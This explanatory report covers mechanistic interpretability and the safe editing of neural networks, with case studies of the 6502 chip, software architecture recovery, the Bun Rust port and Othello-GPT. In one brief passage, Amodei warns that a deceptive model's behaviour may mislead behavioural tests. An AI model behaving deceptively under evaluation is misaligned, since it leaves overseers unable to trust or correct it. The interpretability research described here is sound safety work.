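# Mechanistic interpretability and the safe editing of neural networks

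## What it means to read and edit a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out which parts the network computes with and how they fit together. Researchers often compare it to reverse engineering a machine whose plans are missing. One use is to repair a network. A developer who finds that a network repeats a false claim or relies on a prejudice in its training data may want to change whatever is responsible and leave everything else alone. Researchers disagree about how much of the network they have to understand to do that safely.

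A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input. Reading a network means explaining what some of these numbers do, and editing it means changing some of them on purpose.

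### Weights that nobody wrote

The weights of a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, start out as random numbers. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) with the token that really came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with more text an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the network's general layout, the data and the learning procedure, but nobody chooses the weights that result.

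In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei contrasts neural networks with ordinary software, where a video game character speaks a line because a person programmed it to. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. Developers set the conditions for training, but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain.

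Developers have complete access to a trained neural network: they can print every weight, record every activation, and change a single number and run the same input again. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. But this access does not by itself give developers the understanding they need for editing, which means being able to say what computation a group of numbers carries out and to predict what will happen if they change. A weight of 0.03 has no label, and its effect depends on thousands of other weights that feed into it or use its result. Training lowers the error but does nothing to keep the arrangement of weights easy to interpret.

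Most of the networks relevant to this report are transformers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, describes the design as a set of layers around one running vector. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Because layers add to the vector rather than overwrite it, it serves as a shared memory, and a researcher can ask how much any one component contributed.

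Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, for example, a head can carry information from "Jordan" to the later word "plays". One group of a head's weights determines which earlier position it draws on, and another determines what it copies. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a simple non-linear rule (in the most common textbook case, replacing a negative result with zero) and writes its output back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

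### Features, and why they overlap

Reading a neural network requires a unit to interpret, and the neuron is the obvious candidate. In image classifiers, researchers have found neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. They have also traced connections between such neurons. Amodei describes a car detector that draws on wheel detectors active lower in the picture. Interpreting single neurons seldom works in language models, because most of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

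Researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons or many entries of the vector. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation vector as a sum, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The best-known evidence for this view comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen". The definition of a feature is less settled. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" is not, but it is hard to say why. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and use one they admit is slightly circular, in which a feature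 is a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to.

Polysemantic neurons can arise in two ways. In the first, the features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons. A change of coordinates then separates the features, and an editor can remove one without altering the others. In the second, called superposition, the network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so some features must overlap, and removing one can alter others. The overlaps can be small, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

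Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Even a single active feature disturbs the readings of those it overlaps with. The network can filter out part of this disturbance by replacing negative readings with zero, and rare features seldom cause any because they are seldom active. Overlap therefore becomes worthwhile as features get rarer. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

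An example with three features in two dimensions is enough to show how this makes editing difficult. The features have directions w₁, w₂ and w₃, each of length 1 and at 120 degrees to the other two. The dot product of each direction with itself is therefore 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −½. The network stores the active features by adding their directions. It reads feature i back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with wᵢ and setting negative values to zero.

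If only the first feature is active, its readout is 1. The other two readouts are −½, which is set to zero, so recovery is exact. If the first and second features are both active, each reads 1 − ½ = ½, half the correct value. A network can tolerate this error if it is rare. When each feature is independently active one time in a hundred, two or more are active together in only about one in a hundred of the cases where any is active.

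Suppose an editor tries to remove the first feature by deleting its direction, which means subtracting from every stored vector its component along w₁. Since w₂ has a component of −½ along w₁, the deletion changes w₂ too, and the dot product of the result with the original w₂ is only ¾. The sum of w₂ and w₃ equals −w₁, so the deletion reduces it to zero.

| Features active | Readouts of 1, 2, 3 before | Readouts of 1, 2, 3 after |
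|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first feature is gone in every row, so an editor who checked only for that would report success. An editor who also tested the other features one at a time would find that each had lost a quarter of its strength, but would miss the combination that disappears.

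The editor could remove the first feature cleanly by instead setting to zero the weights that write it into the vector. The second and third features would then read just as they did before, alone or together, and the second would read at full strength even when the first was present in the input. But this edit requires more knowledge, because the editor has to know which weights write the first feature and that they write nothing else. The toy network has a separate set of weights for each feature, but a trained language model doesn't come with a list of which weights write which features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions, connects the lack of clean edits with the lack of good ways to split a network into parts. One attempt at such a split uses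 sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

### What the tools can establish

The standard tools differ in how strong a claim they support, and probes support the weakest. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, without changing the network itself. If a probe can predict from the tenth layer whether a sentence is a question, then the information is present there, but later layers may not use it. Sawant and Krejčí stress this limit, as do Sharkey and colleagues.

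For some purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a network. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". He had in mind a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. A probe that takes little compute and can warn of a problem is useful in that portfolio, even if nobody knows what the network does with the information it detects. An editor also needs to know whether the network uses the information, because erasing information it never uses will not change its behaviour.

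Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average output, and seeing what gets worse. A large effect shows that the network depended on the component, at least on the inputs tried. A result with no effect is harder to interpret, because other components may do the same job. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues against the whole programme, notes that models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are missing.

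Activation patching is more precise. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes to match. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing a sentence about the capital of France. If an activation copied from the matching sentence about Italy makes the model answer "Rome", that activation carries the information about which country is in question, and the later layers use it. Claims of localisation, which say that a behaviour or a fact depends on particular components, usually rest on this kind of evidence. The evidence directly covers only the prompts in the experiment. A component that determines the answer for one wording may matter less for another, and it may also have other functions that the experiment didn't test.

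Circuit analysis aims to show how a network produces its output. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei outlines an example from one of Anthropic's models. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. If this account is right, replacing the Texas feature with one for another state should change the answer to that state's capital, a prediction that patching alone does not provide. Sawant and Krejčí describe the general procedure as a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, propose a role for each part, test the proposal by intervening, and start again when the test fails.

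The cycle is slow. In 2023 a DeepMind team analysed how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performed one specific task. According to AI Frontiers, the work took months, and the components the team had identified accounted for less of the performance when the format of the task changed slightly. The team had found a real but partial explanation.

### Ways of changing a network, and four tests

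Steering changes a network's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. In a well-known example, Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude", researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Turning off the amplification restores the original model. A weight edit makes a lasting change to chosen weights, so the edited network needs no further intervention. The two methods can overlap. In the three-feature example, deleting a direction from the stored vector has the same effect whether a program does it on every run or the editor builds the deletion into the weights once.

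In retraining, the developer supplies new examples or a new measure of success, and the learning procedure adjusts whichever weights reduce the error, perhaps all of them. The developer doesn't have to read the network's internals or choose which weights to change. Developers ordinarily change a model's behaviour this way, so any edit should be compared with it. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers call "just get better data" an extremely strong baseline. They are also interested in combining retraining with editing, for example by removing the direction for an unwanted concept during retraining so that the model learns the task without relying on that concept.

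An edit of any of these kinds has to pass four tests before it deserves to be called safe:

1. It has the intended effect.
2. The effect holds across wordings and contexts, including ones that the editor did not use in making the change.
3. Behaviour outside the target stays as it was. The degree to which this holds is the edit's specificity.
4. Whatever side effects do occur are ones that the editor foresaw.

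The deletion in the three-feature example passes the first two and fails the third. Whether it fails the fourth depends on what the editor knew. An editor who knew only w₁ could not have worked out the whole table beforehand, but one who knew all three directions could have, and might then have gone ahead anyway or chosen a different deletion.

Testing alone can show whether an edit passes the first test and provide much of the evidence for the second. Specificity is harder to establish because "everything else" is unlimited and a test suite samples only some of it. A suite with one feature active at a time would have shown a modest loss but missed the vanishing pair. Reading the network should be especially useful for foresight, because a prediction about inputs that nobody has tried must rest on evidence from elsewhere. That evidence could be a mechanism, but it could also be a long record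 of similar edits on similar networks, with known failure rates.

### How much reading an edit needs

The most demanding view is that researchers should have a near-complete account of a network before they edit it. Its closest prominent advocate is Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, whose *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the goal "to fully understand how neural networks work". Gao argues that knowing the mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what is happening when rival hypotheses are hard to tell apart. He is describing a goal for research, which is a weaker claim than that all editing must wait until the goal is met. The support for the stronger claim comes from superposition. If features overlap throughout the network, the side effects of removing one depend on every feature it overlaps with, and an editor who has mapped a tenth of those features can't rule out damage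 to the rest.

Amodei gives another reason to distrust tests of behaviour, which is that a deceptive model's behaviour may itself be misleading. He would like developers to have something like an MRI, so that they could scan a model, treat it and scan it again, as doctors do with patients. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. He also writes that interpretability "is not an all-or-nothing matter" and that each advance makes problems easier to diagnose, so he would not forbid editing until models are completely understood.

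Google DeepMind's team argues that partial reading, checked against behaviour, is enough: "We do not need near-complete understanding to have significant impact". The team had pursued the ambitious programme itself but announced a change of course in late 2025. It said it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complicated environments and reason at length. The team now chooses a concrete task that stands in for a safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and measures whether it works. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited a case at Anthropic in which simple steering did better than more complex methods.

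The team concedes that interpretability is "weak at being complete or precise", and it deliberately picks uses that don't need high-confidence explanations. Finding out why a model did one suspicious thing is such a use, but guaranteeing that an edit has harmed nothing is not obviously one. The method is also limited by its stand-in task, because success on that task is weak evidence about behaviour the task leaves out. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Gao and Nanda, argues that each side gets something important right and misses something. It credits the pragmatic side with insisting that the work be grounded in actual behaviour.

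Sceptics think that the search for mechanisms is itself a mistake. AI Frontiers compares neural networks with other complex systems. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. The article also argues that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, so the explanation must leave out nearly everything. It first loses the many unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the cases in which a system does harm.

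The argument from size is a strong objection to explaining an entire model in a paragraph. It is a weaker objection to editing, because an editor needs to understand only the target and whatever overlaps with it, which may be a small part of the model. The size of that part has to be measured, and it could be discouragingly large in a heavily superposed network. The point about odd cases seems harder to answer. An edit based on an explanation that is right about typical inputs but omits rare ones will pass most checks of its specificity, then fail in cases where failure does serious harm.

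AI Frontiers also lists interpretability methods that aroused excitement and then disappointed. One was a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. Another was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model. That result is damning for saliency maps, but Sawant and Krejčí class them with the older methods that mechanistic interpretability arose to improve on, so it counts at most indirectly against the newer work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies with successes, including a 2013 image classifier that set a record with the help of a method for looking inside the network, and better steering of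 language models through causal analysis of their internal parts. Most of its examples concern building better networks, and only the steering example concerns changing a network that already exists.

The sceptics instead recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that go with a trait such as honesty and then strengthens or suppresses them. AI Frontiers reports that its author and colleagues have used this method to make models more honest and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. The method still involves reading and changing a network's internals, but at a coarser grain and without requiring a mechanism. On editing, the sceptics are therefore closer to Google DeepMind's team than the title of their article suggests. Both still need to answer the objection that a pattern that tracks honesty on the examples used to find it may overlap with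 other things that nobody has looked for.

These views imply different results for actual edits. If a near-complete account is necessary, edits based on partial readings should repeatedly have side effects that surprise their makers. If partial reading is enough, such surprises should be rare, or ordinary testing should catch them. If mechanisms are a distraction, edits based on them should do no better than coarse steering or plain retraining. Each comparison assumes that someone can tell a correct reading from a merely persuasive one, which requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how the system works. Researchers almost never have this knowledge for trained networks, though they do have it for machines that people designed.

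## A microprocessor and large software systems, read without their blueprints

The MOS 6502 is a 1970s microprocessor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari Video Game System. Engineers know how it works at every level, so anyone who analyses it can check their results. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated copy of the chip to find out how much of that knowledge the methods would recover.

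Engineers explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off. The registers hold the numbers in use, and the arithmetic logic unit adds and subtracts them. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors, which are tiny switches. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would lead towards this kind of description.

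### A chip studied as if it were a brain

The Visual6502 project had already stripped the casing off chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon and traced how 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting wiring diagram was accurate enough for a simulator based on it to run real games. Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour of the chip, much as a neuroscientist might study how an animal reaches for food. The simulated chip only started the games, because the simulator was too slow for real play and had no working controls.

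In an ablation experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that any game may use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to label a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only Donkey Kong needs it. Suppose a transistor helps the chip carry a 1 from one column of a sum to the next, and only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first frame. Disabling the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong from reaching its first frame, but any other program that needs the carry later would also go wrong, as Space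 Invaders might a minute into play.

An editor who relied on the ablation results could damage the chip without noticing. Someone who wanted to stop the chip from running Donkey Kong could disable this transistor and confirm that the other two games still start. The edit would have its intended effect and pass a specificity test limited to those games, but the chip could no longer add correctly.

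Even a correct localisation may explain little. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, describes a neuropsychologist with a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with a faulty display all have a damaged video card, and concludes that the display needs the card. She is right, but she has not learned how the card produces a picture.

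Other methods only observed the chip. Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of what an animal sees, which gives a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing and plotted the rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. None of the five they show has a direct role in setting the brightness, and the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. A probe that predicts brightness from these transistors might succeed for the same reason.

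They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were weakly correlated or not at all, which suggests that the transistors switch independently. But a model based on that assumption was badly wrong about how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often hope to use it to learn how the neurons interact. On the chip, the combination came from very simple interactions and did not show what the transistors were computing.

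Averaging the activity over whole regions of the chip produced rhythms much like those in brain recordings, though they were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. But it also wrongly linked two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

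Dimensionality reduction, which describes the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of a few underlying signals, did somewhat better, though none of the methods found an adder. Jonas and Kording used six signals, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two of the six followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These findings are true, but someone without the list of 25 could not have labelled the signals so easily.

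### Better experiments and a theory to guide them

Jonas and Kording blame neuroscientists' current approach and do not conclude that the chip is beyond their reach. Their first remedy is to control what the chip is doing. If it repeated one arithmetic operation, disabling transistors would show which ones that operation needs. Neuro4ML, a course on neuroscience and machine learning, suggests studying the transistors only while a player tries to move left, to find out how the chip turns that input into movement on the screen.

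The course also recommends disabling several elements together, since disabling them one at a time can miss components that substitute for each other. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, which discusses the chip experiment, adds that damage to one part can disturb activity in distant parts that are not directly connected to it. Removing every element one at a time may therefore still misrepresent what each contributes.

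The timing of an intervention can also matter. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) used the simulated chip as ground truth, as Jonas and Kording had recommended. Its experiments showed that transistor 452 affects most of the chip, but that the effect of disturbing it changes over time. A localisation claim based on an intervention at one moment may therefore not hold at another.

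Neural network researchers can already do some of what the chip experiment left out, such as choosing the inputs and using activation patching to isolate a single difference. The chip results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on probes or single ablations than against circuit analysis.

Circuit analysis still requires some idea of what to look for. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) says that the chip study lacked a theory of which structures perform which computations, and that more data would not have supplied one. Jonas and Kording similarly say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. It is harder to know what to look for in a trained network, because training may produce parts that no engineering textbook describes.

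*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter standard for success. A description should preserve how a system computes its outputs, as well as the outputs themselves. The paper's example is the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies quickly and often relies on a characteristic pattern of connections. A description that gave the right frequencies by a slower method would miss that pattern. Someone editing a system needs to know the method it actually uses, because that is what the edit will change.

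Chips differ from brains and from trained networks, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. But most of the differences they list should have made the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor, it behaves deterministically, and they could run any experiment they liked in the simulator.

### Recovering the design of software

Source code gives a reader many more clues than transistor states do, because programmers write it in words and name its parts. But the overall design of a large program is often hard to find, because the documentation is outdated or missing and repeated changes have obscured the original plan. Software architecture recovery is the attempt to reconstruct that plan from the code, usually by grouping files to match the program's main components.

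Many techniques group files by dependencies, using a graph with a link wherever one file uses something in another. One of these, ACDC, looks for a file that controls access to others. If every path to three image-decoding files passes through a fourth file, ACDC puts all four in one group. Another, Bunch, tries many groupings and keeps those that score high for links within groups relative to links between them. Other techniques use vocabulary. Files that share words such as "certificate" and "encryption" probably have related jobs, even if neither uses the other directly. ARC is one of these techniques, and it groups files by the concerns their text suggests.

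*A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques* (Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic, 2013) tested these techniques on eight open-source systems whose architectures people had recovered and carefully verified. ACDC and ARC routinely did best, but even the best techniques averaged no more than 50 per cent accuracy.

Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Software Architecture Recovery Techniques Using Accurate Dependencies*, asked whether poor input had caused the earlier comparison's poor results. That comparison had relied on "include" statements, in which one file declares that it may use another, but a file can include another without using it, or call a function without naming the file that contains it. In Bash, a program for running typed commands, include statements showed 4 dependencies between the main code files, while the functions and variables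 in use showed 1,035. Accurate dependencies improved the scores in almost every case, by an average of 7 per cent on one measure of similarity to the experts' architecture and 12 per cent on another.

The scores remained low. The table gives ACDC's results with the accurate dependencies. The similarity score depends on how many file moves and group merges it would take to turn the recovered architecture into the experts' version. The last column gives the percentage of the experts' groups that closely match a recovered group, meaning that the files the two groups share make up more than half of the larger one.

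| System | Lines of code | Experts' groups | Similarity | Groups with a close counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, a web browser | 9.7 million | 67 | 70% | 22% |
| ITK, an image-analysis toolkit | 1 million | 11 | 56% | 0% |
| Bash | 115,000 | 14 | 59% | 36% |
| Hadoop, a data-processing system | 87,000 | 67 | 41% | 7% |
| ArchStudio, a software-design tool | 55,000 | 57 | 77% | 56% |

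Other techniques sometimes did better. ARC, for example, reached 49 per cent similarity on Hadoop. But no technique did well on every system, and a high similarity score can be misleading. ACDC divided Chromium into over 2,000 groups, compared with the experts' 67. Merging two groups counts as one operation however many files they hold, so this fragmentation barely lowers the score. When Lutellier and colleagues showed a Chromium developer an architecture from ACDC, he said that most of its groups did not make sense.

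The expert versions are also less certain than the wiring of a chip. Lutellier and colleagues built the one for Chromium by grouping files according to folders and build settings, then correcting the result with its developers over two years. They acknowledge that experts may disagree and that a system may have more than one valid architecture. *The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance* (2019) objects that researchers can tune a technique to fit the ground truth, and that the tuned results are a poor guide to its accuracy where no ground truth exists. Lutellier and colleagues did try various numbers of groups and report only the best results, but an engineer with an undocumented program has no way to know which number is best.

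Newer work relies more on language models. *The Code of Theseus* (2026) traces a shift from grouping files towards having a model write a description of the whole system, and *Generating Software Architecture Description from Source Code using Reverse Engineering* (2025) is one such attempt. In *ArchAgent*, Pan, Mao and colleagues (2026) combine a language model with conventional code analysis. They report significant improvements on large GitHub projects and found that the model's architectures were more accurate when it had information about how parts of the code depend on each other. Results on well-known projects need some caution, because the model's training data may have included their documentation.

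### How engineers change code they only partly understand

Engineers cannot wait until they have recovered a program's whole design before changing it, so they have ways to limit the damage they might do. One is to write tests that record what the program does now, often called characterisation tests. Suppose a billing program rounds half-pennies down and nobody remembers why. Before changing the program, an engineer runs it on a thousand old invoices and saves the totals. After the change, the engineer runs it again and looks for differences. The tests record mistakes as well as correct behaviour, but they let the engineer notice a change to the rounding rule without knowing why the rule exists.

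Engineers also make small changes and run the tests after each one. If a test fails, they know which change to undo. They rely on module boundaries too. A well-separated module communicates with the rest of the program through a few declared functions, so an engineer who keeps those functions working can rewrite the inside after reading only that module. This protection weakens if other parts of the program can alter the module's data without going through those functions.

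The 2026 port of Bun is a test of how far such methods can go. Bun is a program that runs, tests and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to manage memory themselves. Mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks, so he wanted to move to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translate the 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days for around $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

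Sumner replaced everything at once because a gradual rewrite would have required temporary code, but he kept the old structure, so each Zig file became a Rust file that closely resembled it. He tried the procedure on 3 files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for errors. The work was done on a separate branch, and the last Zig version remained the official release after he merged the new code, so he could have reverted to it.

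This procedure required reading each passage in detail, but not a new explanation of the whole design. But Sumner already understood Bun, because he had written the first version himself, and he compared much of the Rust with the Zig by eye.

Bun's tests made the port practical. They are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could run the same tests on the new version. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, calls this "a crucial enabling factor". On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

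The port still introduced 19 known regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A Zig assertion runs in every build, but the matching Rust line is left out of release builds. In one place that line also contained a step the development server needed, so the server worked in debug builds and failed in some users' projects. In another case, text of an unusual length made the program crash. A placeholder value cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A stray letter made the package name "oxfmt" appear on screen as "oxfmtr".

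A passing test guarantees only that the program gave the expected result for that input, in that build and on that machine. Someone could have written a test for each of these faults, but would have had to think of it first. One test failed because it required Bun to reject a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version, which uses less memory for such files, read it successfully. A person had to judge that this change was an improvement.

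After the original tests, an automated system ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times on widely varied inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began using the Rust version in June 2026, and Willison confirmed this by inspecting his own copy. Sumner says barely anyone noticed. He has fixed all 19 known regressions and counts 128 older bugs that the new version removes, but nobody knows how many regressions remain undiscovered.

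### Which safeguards a neural network lacks

Developers of neural networks have some of these protections. They can keep a copy of the old weights and restore it exactly if an edit goes wrong. They can also compare a network's answers to many prompts before and after the edit, but the results are harder to interpret. If an engineer changes only the code that reads one type of file, the program will usually treat other files as before, because the changed code does not run. In a typical transformer every token passes through every layer, so an edit may slightly shift the scores for almost any text, and someone has to decide which shifts matter. Keeping the edit small does not remove the problem, since even a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

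Neural networks have no dependable module boundaries. Attention heads and layers are separate parts of the design, but they share a residual stream, and no declared interface limits what information one part may take from another. Someone editing a network therefore cannot read a single layer and assume that the rest of the network depends on it in only a few known ways.

A network also has nothing like a compiler. At one stage of the Bun port, Rust's compiler found about 16,000 errors before the program could run, and each pointed to a place that needed repair. A network with badly chosen weights will usually still run and produce an answer. The port's reviewers could also compare each new file with a Zig original that people had written to be readable. A person editing a network has only the old weights for comparison, unless someone manages to translate them into code.

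## A network trained on Othello moves: testing a probe by editing what it finds

Researchers can get some ground truth for a trained network by training it on data whose underlying state they know exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. The rules determine where every disc lies after any sequence of moves, so anyone who claims to have found a representation of the board inside the network can check the claim square by square.

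Othello's two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are full but doesn't directly show who holds them.

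Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that predicts the next square played from the list of squares played so far. Each square is one of 60 arbitrary tokens, and nothing in the input indicates that there is a board or that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller set of tournament games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the random-game version, 5.17 per cent for the tournament version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

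Memorised games cannot explain why the network predicts legal moves. Li and colleagues trained a network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

### What the probes found

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after each layer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three answers and picks the answer with the highest sum. Their nonlinear probe was a small neural network, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways. The table gives each probe's error rate at its best layer.

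| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on tournament games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network serves as a control because even random weights preserve some information about the moves, which lets a probe do better than answering "empty" every time, which is wrong 47 per cent of the time. But on the untrained network the nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one, so its success on the trained networks depended on something that training had added.

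The nonlinear probe may still have computed part of the board itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe computed the board and the network did not. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by itself. To test a probe that labels words by part of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The network cannot have learned them, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 97 per cent on the real labels and 95 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of 2 points, so its high accuracy is little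 evidence of what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech.

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to choose moves. In the microprocessor, similarly, a few transistors tracked the brightness of the screen without setting it. To find out, researchers have to change the network's representation of the board and see whether its moves change too.

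### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues changed one square at a time:

1. They gave the network a partial game and used the probe to read the board.
2. They chose one square and a new state for it, for example turning a white disc on E6 black.
3. They adjusted the activations at the latest move, in small steps, until the probe read the altered board. Each step followed the gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces the gap between the probe's reading and the target.
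4. They let the next layer run, adjusted its output in the same way, and continued to the last layer.
5. They counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and compared the two lists.

The procedure changed the network's activations but not its weights, so this is steering. It pushed the activations towards a different reading by the probe and used no information about which moves should follow, so any change in the predicted moves had to come from the network's own later computation.

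An error was either a legal move missing from the network's list or an illegal move on it. Over 1,000 positions that could arise in real play, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average. Without the edit, the average was 2.68, measured against the altered board's legal moves. Errors come in pairs because an illegal move takes the place of each missing legal one, so at most about 60 of the 1,000 cases contained any mistake. Li and colleagues then tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce. The average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. These positions could not have appeared in the network's training, so this result is better evidence that it computes legal moves from something like a board.

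Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit because later layers partly undid it. When they changed a disc after one layer, the next layer could restore the original colour, apparently from information the edit had not reached. Starting the edits too late also failed, because the network then had too few layers left to recompute its moves.

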